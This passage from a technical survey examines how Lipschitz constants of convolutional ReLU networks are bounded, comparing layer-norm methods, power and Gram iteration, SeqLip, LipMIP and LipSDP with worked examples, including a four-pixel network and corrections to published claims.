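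| LipBound | 0.992 | 0.984 |

LipBound's ratios are the closest to 1, but they are below 1, which is impossible for an upper bound, so they evidently lack the grid correction. Correcting them by a factor of 1.25 gives 1.24 for one channel, slightly better than the reshaped-kernel bound's 1.29, and 1.23 for 32 channels, clearly better than its 1.44. The reference values are also approximate because, according to Araujo's thesis, they came from an iterative method for large matrices instead of a full decomposition. Such methods normally give slightly low values, which would make the ratios look larger than they are.

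The table also omits the case in which LipBound is weakest. A general kernel has four dimensions, but the sizes in the table have only three, so one of the two channel counts was apparently 1. With a single output channel, the sum over output channels has only one term and does not loosen the bound.

With many output channels, LipBound sums squared peaks that may occur at different frequencies or for different inputs. For the layer with kernels (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), LipBound is √(4² + 2²) = 4.47, although the full response peaks at 4. A layer that copies 64 channels unchanged has norm 1, but each output channel contributes a peak of 1, so LipBound is √64 = 8. LipBound can exceed the peak of the full response by a factor of up to the square root of the number of output channels, which is 22.6 for 512 channels.

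### Bounds from the reshaped kernel

It takes less computation to skip the frequencies and multiply the norm of the reshaped kernel by the overlap factor, which is 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel. In *Fantastic Four* (2019), Singla and Feizi reshape the kernel in four ways and use the smallest of the four norms.

The choice of matrix shape can change the bound a lot. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 1.732 when flattened into a row, which gives a bound of 5.196. As a 3 × 3 matrix, the same kernel is the identity, which has norm 1 and gives a bound of 3. This second bound equals the peak of the response, because the kernel triples a constant image.

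Singla and Feizi found that their bound was within 1.5 times the exact circular norm in every layer they tested except the first. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* later showed that bounds of this kind also hold for zero padding, because they limit the layer's response at every frequency.

Grishina and colleagues tightened the approach in 2024 by treating the kernel as a four-dimensional array instead of flattening it. A reshaped kernel's norm allows any pattern of values within a patch, while their tensor norm allows only patterns that are the product of a vertical profile, a horizontal profile and a mix of channels. This restriction can't make the norm larger, and it excludes nothing that matters for the peak because every wave has this form. Like the other reshaped-kernel bounds, theirs doesn't depend on the image size.

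### Why power iteration gives no upper bound

Many programs estimate the norm by power iteration. They start with a random vector and multiply it repeatedly by the matrix W and its transpose, which turns it towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which W stretches the current vector. W cannot stretch any vector by more than the norm, so the estimate is a lower bound.

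The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has norm 3. Starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. Starting from (1, −1), which the matrix leaves unchanged, the estimate stays at 1. A random starting vector is very unlikely to get stuck this way, but it can lie close to such a direction and take a long time to move away from it.

Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, as they often are in a convolution because neighbouring frequencies have similar responses. For the filter (1, 2, 1) applied to 32 values with circular padding, the largest singular value is 4 and the next is 3.962. On larger images the frequencies are closer together, so convergence is even slower.

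The error is small for one layer but grows with depth. In the table above, ten steps gave 97.2% of the norm for 32-channel kernels. If each of 20 layers had that error, the product of the estimates would be 57% of the correct product, and any radius computed from it would be 1.76 times the correct radius.

Despite this, the method remains common. Luo and colleagues include it in their 2026 review of estimation methods, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends it for computing the product bound. Its use is most doubtful in networks that are supposed to have a guaranteed constant. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) rescales a kernel by either the Fourier norm or an estimate from five steps of power iteration, and claims that both bring the layer's norm down to at most 1. The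 claim doesn't hold for power iteration, because dividing by an estimate that is too low leaves the norm above 1.

### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues replaced power iteration with a method that approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest singular value.

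The method then replaces the matrix G with G*G, its conjugate transpose times itself, which squares every singular value. Repeating this makes the largest value dominate the others. After s squarings, taking the matching root of the Frobenius norm gives

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(s+1).

The sum always contains the largest singular value, and the other terms can only add to it, so every iterate is an upper bound. Stopping early only makes the bound looser. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 1, successive bounds are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006. The entries grow so fast that a program has to rescale the matrix at every step and restore the scale at the end.

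Delattre and colleagues compared power iteration and Gram iteration on random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. On average, power iteration was 3.3% too low after 10 steps and 0.14% too low after 100. Gram iteration was 0.0007% too high after 10 steps. It is least accurate when all of a matrix's singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal layer. For such a 64 × 64 matrix, the bound is still 6.7% too high after five squarings, and each further squaring roughly halves the excess.

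Gram iteration needs the matrix itself, whereas power iteration only needs to run the layer. This rules out Gram iteration on the full unrolled matrix. With circular padding, however, Gram iteration can process the small channel matrices at all frequencies in parallel, and the largest result bounds the norm of the circular layer.

Delattre and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 follow-up that the 2023 method had no guarantee for zero padding, and they offered two remedies. One multiplies the circular bound by a correction for frequencies between the grid points. The other runs Gram iteration on the kernel instead of the matrix, by convolving the kernel with a reversed copy of itself and summing over the output channels. Each step gives a longer kernel, and the matching root of the sum of its absolute weights bounds the norm.

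For example, the absolute weights of (1, 1, −1) add up to 3, which is already an upper bound. One step produces the kernel (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1), whose absolute weights add up to 5, so the new bound is √5 ≈ 2.236. This equals the peak of the original kernel's frequency response.

This calculation doesn't use the image size, so it converges to the peak rather than to the norm of a particular zero-padded layer. For the kernel (1, 2, 1) applied to four values, it gives 4, while the norm is 3.618. The difference is small on realistic image sizes. In tests on random 3 × 3 kernels with 32 × 32 inputs, Delattre and colleagues found this version the most accurate of the methods they compared. Power iteration's estimate was still below the true norm after 100 steps.

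Some training algorithms now use Gram iteration too, because they need a matrix with norm at most 1 before they can make it orthogonal. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) takes its upper bound for convolutions from Delattre and colleagues. *Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton–Schulz in Matrix Optimizers* (2026) uses a related bound for ordinary weight matrices and finds it nearly tight for every type of matrix tested.

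### How far apart are circular and zero padding?

Araujo and colleagues measured circular norms at only 43% and 67% of the true norm, which would make the Fourier method useless for zero-padded layers. Delattre and colleagues measured something very different on ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on photographs. These are five of its 20 convolutional layers, with sizes given as output channels × input channels × kernel:

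| Layer | Zero padding, power iteration | Circular, Gram iteration | Singla and Feizi | LipBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 15.91 | 15.91 | 28.89 | 22.25 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.32 | 17.59 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 4.41 | 4.39 | 6.78 | 21.93 |
| 512 × 256 × 1 × 1 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 11.87 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 | 7.43 | 7.48 | 7.60 | 57.33 |

The circular and zero-padded values agree to within 1% in all 20 layers. The circular value is usually the same or slightly higher, but in the third row it is lower by only half a percent, even though Delattre and colleagues describe their bound as always above the reference. The reference comes from power iteration, which can only underestimate the norm, so the circular value is also below the true zero-padded norm. This is a real case of the padding error that the kernel (1, −1) shows.

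The wrap-around of circular padding can't explain the low ratios on images of normal size, although Araujo's thesis attributes them to it. The frequencies of an n × n circular layer form a grid with n angles per direction, so the grid correction applies here too. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the circular norm is at least 1 − 2/n times the peak, and hence at least that fraction of the zero-padded norm. On a 32 × 32 image, this fraction is 94%. A ratio of 0.431 would require an image at most three pixels wide.

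An error in the calculation is more likely. For single-channel kernels, the ratio is 0.431 (standard deviation 0.042) for the circular norm and 1.293 (standard deviation 0.126) for the reshaped-kernel bound. The circular norm's ratio and standard deviation are both exactly a third of the bound's, and Singla and Feizi multiply the norm of the reshaped kernel by 3 to get their bound. The calculation therefore seems to have used the norm of the raw 3 × 3 kernel as the circular norm, without taking a Fourier transform over the image.

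Software libraries store the four dimensions of a kernel in different orders, and a program that mistakenly applied the transform to the two channel dimensions would produce exactly this result for a single-channel kernel. This explanation is a guess, and the figures for 32 channels don't show the same simple ratio. Either way, the measurements on ResNet18 are more credible, because the Fourier method, Gram iteration and power iteration give nearly the same norms there.

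On ResNet18, whose layers have many channels, LipBound is between 1.4 and 7.7 times too high, and is worst for a layer with 512 output channels. The bound of Singla and Feizi is at most 1.82 times too high, in the first layer. For one 1 × 1 layer, it is 2.03, slightly below the norm of 2.05. Patches don't overlap in a 1 × 1 convolution, so the bound should be exact, and the shortfall must come from the power iteration used to compute it.

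### How much of the gap comes from single layers

Delattre and colleagues also measured what these differences do to the bound for a whole network. For each method they combined the layer values into one bound, then divided it by the bound obtained from power iteration with zero padding. The average ratios were:

| Network | Circular, Gram iteration | Singla and Feizi | LipBound |
|---|---|---|---|
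| VGG16 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 | 84,000 | about 10⁹⁶ |

Loose layer bounds alone can therefore inflate the bound for a whole network by one to nearly a hundred orders of magnitude. A published bound for a deep network means little unless it comes with the method used to compute the layer norms.

Accurate layer norms nearly eliminate this part of the excess. The ratios for Gram iteration stay below 2 even for 152 layers, and they are partly inflated because power iteration underestimates the reference. Norms computed for circular padding are not guaranteed to bound those of zero-padded layers, but using the frequencies of a slightly larger image gives a guaranteed bound with little extra computation. In these networks, errors in the layer norms therefore need to loosen the product bound by no more than about a factor of two in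 total. Any larger gap between the product bound and the network's true Lipschitz constant must come from multiplying the layer norms together.

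## Why does multiplying accurate layer norms still overshoot?

The product bound equals a network's Lipschitz constant only when the change that each layer amplifies most comes out as the change that the next layer amplifies most, and every ReLU lets it through. Most networks fall short of this at every layer, and because the shortfalls multiply, the bound overshoots by more than any single layer would suggest.

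### The product bound and when it is exact

Take two functions in a row, with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂. For inputs x and y, the outputs of the first function differ by at most L₁‖x − y‖. The second function magnifies that difference by at most L₂, so the combination has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₁L₂. The same argument extends to any number of layers. A ReLU layer has constant 1, because replacing negative numbers by zero never moves two numbers further apart. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K and ReLUs between them, this gives

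L ≤ ‖W_K‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖.

Szegedy and colleagues used this bound in 2013. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extended it to networks with branches. Its program, AutoLip, multiplies the constants along each path through the network and adds the products where paths meet.

The proof needs a valid constant for every step, including pooling. Scaman and Virmaux give max pooling a constant of 1, which is right only if the pooling windows don't overlap. AlexNet pools over 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2, so one value can be the maximum of four windows at once. Raising that value by 1 raises four outputs by 1, which is a change of length 2. AlexNet has three such layers, so a product that counts each as 1 may have to be multiplied by up to 8 to give a proven upper bound.

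The bound is exact only if the change that the first layer amplifies most keeps its full length through the ReLUs and then points in the direction that the second layer amplifies most. The ReLUs multiply the change by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, so it keeps its full length only if every unit that carries part of it is on. As Scaman and Virmaux point out, a diagonal matrix can do little to turn one direction into another, so the two directions must nearly match before the change reaches the ReLUs.

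Two blurring layers in a row meet these conditions. With circular padding, the kernel (1, 2, 1) amplifies constant signals most, by a factor of 4, and the output is also constant. If the signal is positive, all the ReLUs are on and a second (1, 2, 1) layer amplifies it by 4 again, so the product bound of 16 is exact. The bound stays exact for any number of single-channel circular layers with positive weights, because they all amplify constant signals most.

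### A network of four pixels

Now change the second kernel to (1, −2, 1), which compares each pixel with its two neighbours. The network takes four pixels, applies the first kernel with circular padding, then the ReLUs, then the second kernel, and has no biases. Its two matrices are

```
A =  2 1 0 1        B = -2  1  0  1
     1 2 1 0             1 -2  1  0
     0 1 2 1             0  1 -2  1
     1 0 1 2             1  0  1 -2
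```

For waves that advance by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° per pixel, the first layer's frequency response is 4, 2, 0 and 2. The second layer's is 0, −2, −4 and −2. Each layer has norm 4, so the product bound is again 16.

Without the ReLUs, the two layers' responses would multiply to 0, −4, 0 and −4, so the combination would have norm 4. Each layer removes the signal that the other amplifies most. The first removes the alternating signal, and the second removes the constant signal.

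With the ReLUs, the Jacobian is BDA, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of the four units that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The units have 16 possible on/off patterns, but rotating a pattern around the circle doesn't change the norm, so we need to check only six.

| Units on | Norm of BDA | Does any input produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes |
| One | 6 | Yes |
| Two adjacent | 4.47 | Yes |
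| Two opposite | 8 | No |
| Three | 5.12 | Yes |
| All four | 4 | Yes |

With one unit on, the Jacobian is a column of B times a row of A. Both have length √6, so the norm is √6 × √6 = 6. The largest entry in the table occurs when two opposite units are on. The first layer turns the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1), of length 2, into (4, 4, 4, 4). If only the first and third units were on, the ReLUs would output (4, 0, 4, 0), and the second layer would turn this into (−8, 8, −8, 8), of length 16. Switching off the other two units would convert part of the constant signal into the alternating signal that the second layer amplifies most.

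However, no input can produce this pattern. The first layer's outputs always satisfy y₁ + y₃ = y₂ + y₄, since both sides equal twice the sum of the pixels. If y₁ and y₃ are positive, y₂ or y₄ must be positive too. One unit can be on alone; for example, the input (3, −1, −5, −1) gives (4, −4, −12, −4). The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore exactly 6.

The product bound is 16 but the network's exact Lipschitz constant is 6, for two reasons. The layers are misaligned, so even the worst conceivable activation pattern gives 8. No input can produce that pattern, which lowers the constant from 8 to 6. A certificate based on the product bound would have three-eighths of the radius that the exact constant allows.

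The network's Lipschitz constant is 6 with ReLUs and 4 without them, even though a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, prove that the ratio of the constant with ReLUs to the constant without them can be arbitrarily large, even with two inputs and three hidden units. The norm of the product of the weight matrices is therefore not an upper bound on the network's constant. They also show that ReLUs can at most halve the constant of a network with one hidden layer and one output. This limit doesn't hold with two hidden layers. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero everywhere, but would be −x without the ReLUs.

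### How fragile the second saving is

Biases affect which activation patterns occur, but they don't appear in the weight matrices. A convolutional layer adds the same bias to every position in a channel, so in the four-pixel network y₁ + y₃ = y₂ + y₄ still holds, and two opposite units still can't be the only ones on. A fully connected layer can have a separate bias for each unit. With biases of 1, −1, 1 and −1, an all-zero input switches on only the first and third units, and the Lipschitz constant becomes 8. Both networks have the same weight matrices, so any valid bound computed from those matrices alone must be at least 8, even for the convolutional network, whose constant is 6.

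A small change to the kernel has a similar effect. With (1, 2.1, 1) in the first layer, the response to the alternating signal is 0.1 instead of zero. The input (10, −10, 10, −10) then produces (1, −1, 1, −1), which activates two opposite units. The Lipschitz constant rises from 6 to 8.2, while the product bound rises only from 16 to 16.4. Only strongly alternating inputs produce the steep pattern, so a local constant for smooth images could still be much smaller than 8.2.

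### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux designed a second method, SeqLip, to correct the overestimate caused by misalignment. For a network with one hidden layer, it tries every on/off pattern, reachable or not, and returns the largest norm, which is 8 for the four-pixel network.

With more layers there are too many combinations to try, so SeqLip splits the network. It decomposes each weight matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. It then takes the square root of each inner matrix's stretches and assigns one copy to the ReLU layer before the matrix and one to the ReLU layer after it. This gives a product with one factor per ReLU layer, and SeqLip can maximise each factor separately. The result is still an upper bound, but it loses some accuracy because the ReLU patterns that maximise the separate factors may not maximise the norm of the whole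 network when combined.

A layer of 20 units has about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. For larger layers, a version called Greedy SeqLip searches for the maximum using gradient steps, and for very large matrices it keeps only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can make the result too low, so the greedy figures are strictly estimates, although Scaman and Virmaux list them among their upper bounds. On networks small enough to check, the greedy search came within 1% of the exact maximum.

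Suppose each layer stretches one direction far more than any other, and these directions are unrelated from one layer to the next. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so without ReLUs, almost none of one layer's stretched output would lie along the direction the next layer stretches most. A well-chosen ReLU pattern increases this share by keeping only the entries where the two directions agree in sign. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the share then approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, as the dimension grows. For five linear layers with four ReLU layers between them, SeqLip would be π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the product bound.

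In practice, the reduction is smaller for convolutional layers. A convolution usually has many singular values close to the largest one, so if its most amplified direction is blocked, another is amplified nearly as much.

### How the loss grows with depth

Scaman and Virmaux trained fully connected networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic function of two variables. Because each network had only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest point and get a lower bound close to the true Lipschitz constant.

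| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

When depth increases from four layers to ten, the steepest slope on the grid grows by a factor of 2.6 and the product bound grows by a factor of 583. Spread evenly over the ReLU layers, the gap ratio is a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per layer. At a factor of 2 per layer, it would reach about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers.

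SeqLip reduces the ten-layer bound by a factor of 7.8, but a factor of 144 remains. Some of this remaining factor arises because SeqLip's maximum includes activation patterns that no input produces, and the rest because SeqLip loses accuracy when it splits the network, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

For convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, SeqLip helped by a similar amount. The ten-layer convolutional network had a product bound of 4.5 million and a Greedy SeqLip estimate of 820,000, while the steepest slope that simulated annealing, a random search, found was 107.8. That figure is probably too low, because the same search found only 5.77 on the ten-layer network in the table, a third of what the grid found. But it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands to explain the gap. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36.2 million and the Greedy SeqLip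 estimate was 5.45 million.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, also varied depth alone, training fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. From the second hidden layer on, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3 and the lower bound roughly as depth squared. By these fits, the ratio of the product bound to the lower bound more than triples between two and five hidden layers. In ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

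### Residual blocks and batch normalisation

Deep image classifiers such as ResNet50 consist mostly of residual blocks. Each block computes x + g(x), where g is a short stack of convolutional layers and x skips past them unchanged. If g has Lipschitz constant C, then

‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + C)‖x − y‖,

so the block contributes a factor of 1 + C to the product bound. Khromov and Singh state that the block's constant equals 1 + C, but the argument only shows that it is at most 1 + C. If g(x) = −x/2, for instance, the block computes x/2. Its constant is 0.5, and the bound gives 1.5.

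The bound is exact only if the input change that g amplifies most comes out in the same direction, so that the changes from the two branches add fully. If g rotates its input by a quarter turn, then C = 1 and the bound for the block is 2, but x and g(x) are perpendicular, so the block lengthens every vector by a factor of only √2. For 16 such blocks in sequence, as many as ResNet50 has residual blocks, the bound is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, while the true constant is 256.

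A change can take either branch at each of the 16 blocks, so it can reach the output along 65,536 paths. Multiplying out the factors 1 + C gives one term for each path. The bound therefore adds the largest possible effect of every path, as though they all changed the output in the same direction, but in a real network many of these effects partly cancel.

Batch normalisation can loosen the bound further. It scales each channel by a fixed number, which tends to be large if the channel's values varied little during training. Khromov and Singh bound the whole layer by the largest of these numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies one channel by 10 and another by 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together the two steps leave every signal unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but each step has norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100. Merging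 batch normalisation into a convolution directly before it avoids this overestimate, because the norm is then computed for the two steps combined.

### A check on random networks

A network with random weights shows how much misalignment alone can make the product of layer norms overshoot, because training has not adjusted its layers to each other. The common He initialisation draws the weights W of a layer with N inputs and N outputs from a normal distribution with variance 2/N. For an input x, the squared length of Wx is then 2‖x‖² on average. The ReLUs remove about half of this, so a typical signal keeps its length from layer to layer.

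The spectral norm of such a matrix is close to 2√2, or about 2.83, when N is large. The product bound is therefore about 33,000 for ten of these layers and about a billion for 20, although a typical signal comes out the same length as it went in. The direction that one layer amplifies by 2.83 is unrelated to the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

How much a network stretches a typical signal doesn't limit how much it can stretch the worst one, so bounding the Lipschitz constant requires a separate proof. Geuchen and colleagues studied random ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers, a single output and last-layer weights of variance 1. With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d, whatever the width. For deeper and sufficiently wide networks, they proved a lower bound of order √d, but their upper bound on the average constant contained the factor (2√2)ᴸ. The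 gap between these two bounds grows exponentially with depth, by the same factor per layer as the product bound.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed that gap for networks without biases. With high probability, the constant lies within fixed factors of

√(d · (1 + ln L)).

Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by about 2.4 and the product bound by about 10⁴⁵. If the biases are drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution, the same lower bound holds, and the proven upper bound grows with the square root of the depth instead of exponentially.

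Their proof also shows that the gradient at a single fixed input already has length of order √d. These networks are therefore almost as steep at an ordinary input as at their steepest point, so the sensitivity measured at such an input is a good estimate of their Lipschitz constant.

The theorem requires the width to be at least of order d·L⁶·ln(eL). For a 32 × 32 colour image and ten hidden layers, that is about ten billion units per layer, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks before training. In Khromov and Singh's depth experiment, each added layer reduced the lower bound before training but increased it after training. Training makes deep networks steeper in a way that random weights don't predict, so these results show that the product bound can be exponentially loose but don't measure how loose it is for a trained classifier.

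Only a small fraction of the conceivable activation patterns can occur in a random network. According to Dirksen and colleagues, such a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of N units each has at most (eN/(d + 1)) to the power L(d + 1) patterns. For 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units, this is about 10⁷⁹. A method that lets each of the 3,000 units be on or off independently takes its maximum over about 10⁹⁰³ patterns, most of which the network cannot produce.

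### Why nobody computes the exact constant instead

Checking the four-pixel network took six cases. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 ReLUs and about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible on/off patterns, too many to check one by one. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so there is probably no efficient shortcut.

Their proof uses a network with one output that adds up its hidden units. The gradient is then the sum of the weight rows of the units that are on. If the rows are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the rows. Switching on more units can shorten the sum as well as lengthen it. For example, the rows (3, 0) and (−2, 1) add up to (1, 1), which is shorter than either. Finding the best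 subset is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard. The problem is therefore hard even when every pattern is reachable.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that approximating the constant is hard too. They related the problem to finding the largest set of points in a graph, no two of which are connected, both when input changes are measured by the sum of the absolute changes and when they are measured by the largest single change. Unless 3SAT, a standard logic problem, can be solved much faster than expected, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) for any c > 0, where d here is the size of the network's description.

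Luo and colleagues repeat this result in their 2026 review without the restriction to those two measures. A weaker version does carry over to Euclidean length. Switching measures changes the constant by at most a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs, so no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within a factor much better than √d. These results rule out an efficient method that is accurate for every network, but not one that works well for the networks people train.

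Jordan and Dimakis also built the first exact method, LipMIP, for the same two measures. It gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses linear inequalities to tie that variable to the sign of the unit's input. Further inequalities describe how the gradient passes back through the units that are on. A standard solver then searches for the input with the largest gradient. Because the network's input is itself a variable in the problem, the constraints exclude on/off patterns that no input produces.

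A computed gradient can be wrong where the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1. PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Geuchen and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which an activation pattern that occurs only along a line raises the computed constant from √2 to √5. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such cases arise only for exceptional weights, but these cases can still mislead anyone who takes a single computed gradient as a lower bound.

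Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the error of other methods. On networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, the product bound was 3.1 times the exact local constant. On networks with hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, trained on synthetic data, it was 11 times the exact constant. SeqLip's figures were 2.2 times the exact constant on the first set and 2.0 times on the second. Part of this excess comes from converting Euclidean bounds to the other measure and from comparing bounds for all inputs with constants for a limited region.

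The largest gradient among randomly sampled inputs, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, was 42% below the exact value on the digit networks and 33% below it on the synthetic ones. These lower bounds were too small by a factor of at most 1.7, while the product bounds were too large by a factor of 3 to 11. Computing the exact constant with LipMIP took about 69 seconds on average for the digit networks, which have only 60 hidden units, and the running time can grow exponentially with network size.

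### Which causes are specific to convolution

Misaligned layers, unreachable patterns, residual branches and separately bounded normalisation layers loosen the product bound in any deep network, with or without convolutions. For the fully connected networks in the depth table, the product bound overshoots by a factor of up to about a thousand.

Single-channel circular convolutional layers all act on the same set of waves, so two of them are aligned if their responses peak at the same frequency. A layer that blurs peaks at low frequencies, while one that detects edges peaks at high ones. With several channels, the layers' small matrices at each frequency can also be misaligned. Without ReLUs, we could easily correct for this by multiplying the layers' matrices at each frequency and taking the largest norm among the products. ReLUs prevent this because they mix frequencies. For example, switching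 off every second unit turns a constant signal into equal parts of a constant signal and an alternating one.

Weight sharing also limits which activation patterns occur. After a blurring kernel, neighbouring units in a channel receive similar inputs, so they tend to be on or off together. A method doesn't use this correlation if it treats the unrolled matrix as an ordinary weight matrix and lets every unit switch independently.

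The product bound uses only the norm of each layer, so the size of the unrolled matrix doesn't loosen it. But a large matrix makes a tighter bound harder to compute, because correcting for misalignment also requires the directions that each layer amplifies, and a 64-channel layer on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 of them. Scaman and Virmaux kept only 200 per layer for AlexNet, so their estimate lacks the guarantee required for a certificate.

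## How much of the gap does semidefinite programming recover, and what does unrolling add?

LipSDP corrects for misaligned layers but not for activation patterns that no input produces. For the four-pixel network, it lowers the bound from 16 to 8, while the true Lipschitz constant is 6. On small convolutional image classifiers, methods of this kind lowered the product bound by factors between 1.4 and 29. Unrolling the convolutions can tighten the bound further, but the computation is feasible only for very small networks.

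### From one ReLU to a matrix inequality

A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of some unknown numbers, subject to the condition that a symmetric matrix built from them is positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv is at least 0 for every vector v. For example, the matrix with rows (p, 1) and (1, q) is positive semidefinite exactly when p and q are positive and pq is at least 1, so the smallest possible value of p + q is 2, at p = q = 1. Semidefinite programs are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. The computing time grows polynomially with the problem's size.

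Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the search for a Lipschitz bound into such a program. Take a network with one hidden layer and compare two inputs. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, Δv = W₁Δx the difference in what enters the ReLUs, and Δz the difference in what leaves them. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so each Δzᵢ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, which means that

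Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

The biases cancel in the differences. To prove that U is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, we have to show that U²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² is never negative. It is enough to find numbers tᵢ ≥ 0, called multipliers, such that

U²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² ≥ 2 Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δz, because the right-hand side is never negative for a real ReLU layer. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, this condition says that the following matrix is positive semidefinite:

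```
 U²I        -W₁ᵀT
-TW₁     2T - W₂ᵀW₂
```

The entries are linear in U² and the multipliers, so minimising U² is a semidefinite program. Any multipliers that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, even if they don't minimise U².

Deeper networks have a set of multipliers for each ReLU layer. For two hidden layers, the matrix in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* becomes

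```
 I       -W₁ᵀT₁     0        0
-T₁W₁     2T₁     -W₂ᵀT₂     0
 0       -T₂W₂     2T₂     -W₃ᵀ
 0         0       -W₃      U²I
```

Each layer shares entries only with its neighbours, so most of the blocks are zero.

### The four-pixel network

The four-pixel network has one multiplier for each of its four ReLUs. Rotating the pixels around the circle leaves both weight matrices unchanged, so if one set of multipliers proves a bound, its rotated copies prove the same bound. The condition is linear in the multipliers, so the average of these copies also proves it. The averaged multipliers are all equal, so we can use a single value t for all four units.

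With equal multipliers, the matrix splits into one small matrix per wave. If a and b are the two layers' responses to a wave, the small matrix is

```
 U²      -ta
-ta    2t - b²
```

For the alternating signal, a = 0 and b = −4, so 2t − 16 can't be negative and t must be at least 8. For the constant signal, a = 4 and b = 0, and the condition becomes 2tU² ≥ 16t², or U² ≥ 8t. Since t is at least 8, U² must be at least 64. The other two waves, with a = 2 and b = −2, require only U² ≥ 21.3 when t = 8. The LipSDP bound is therefore exactly 8.

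The worst conceivable activation pattern, with two opposite units on, also has norm 8. In any network, LipSDP's bound is at least the norm of the worst conceivable pattern, because its inequalities allow each unit to take any slope between 0 and 1 independently of the others. It is at most the product bound U = ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖, because setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² proves that bound. In the four-pixel network, LipSDP removes all the excess from misalignment but none from unreachable patterns. No bound computed from the weights alone could be lower, because the Lipschitz constant also depends on the biases.

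### An error in the original version

The program published in 2019 also allowed multipliers that couple two units. These rely on the inequality

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δz₁ + Δz₂) ≥ 0,

which is false. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the input of another rises from −3 to −1. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays at zero, so the left-hand side is 1 × (1 − 2 − 1) = −2.

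The error can produce invalid certificates. If we allow coupling between neighbouring units of the four-pixel network, the program returns 4, but the true constant is 6. Other researchers later corrected the method by restricting T to diagonal matrices, and we use that version here. The review by Luo and colleagues still cites the 2019 lemma for the permitted multipliers, so anyone implementing LipSDP from that review should check that T is diagonal.

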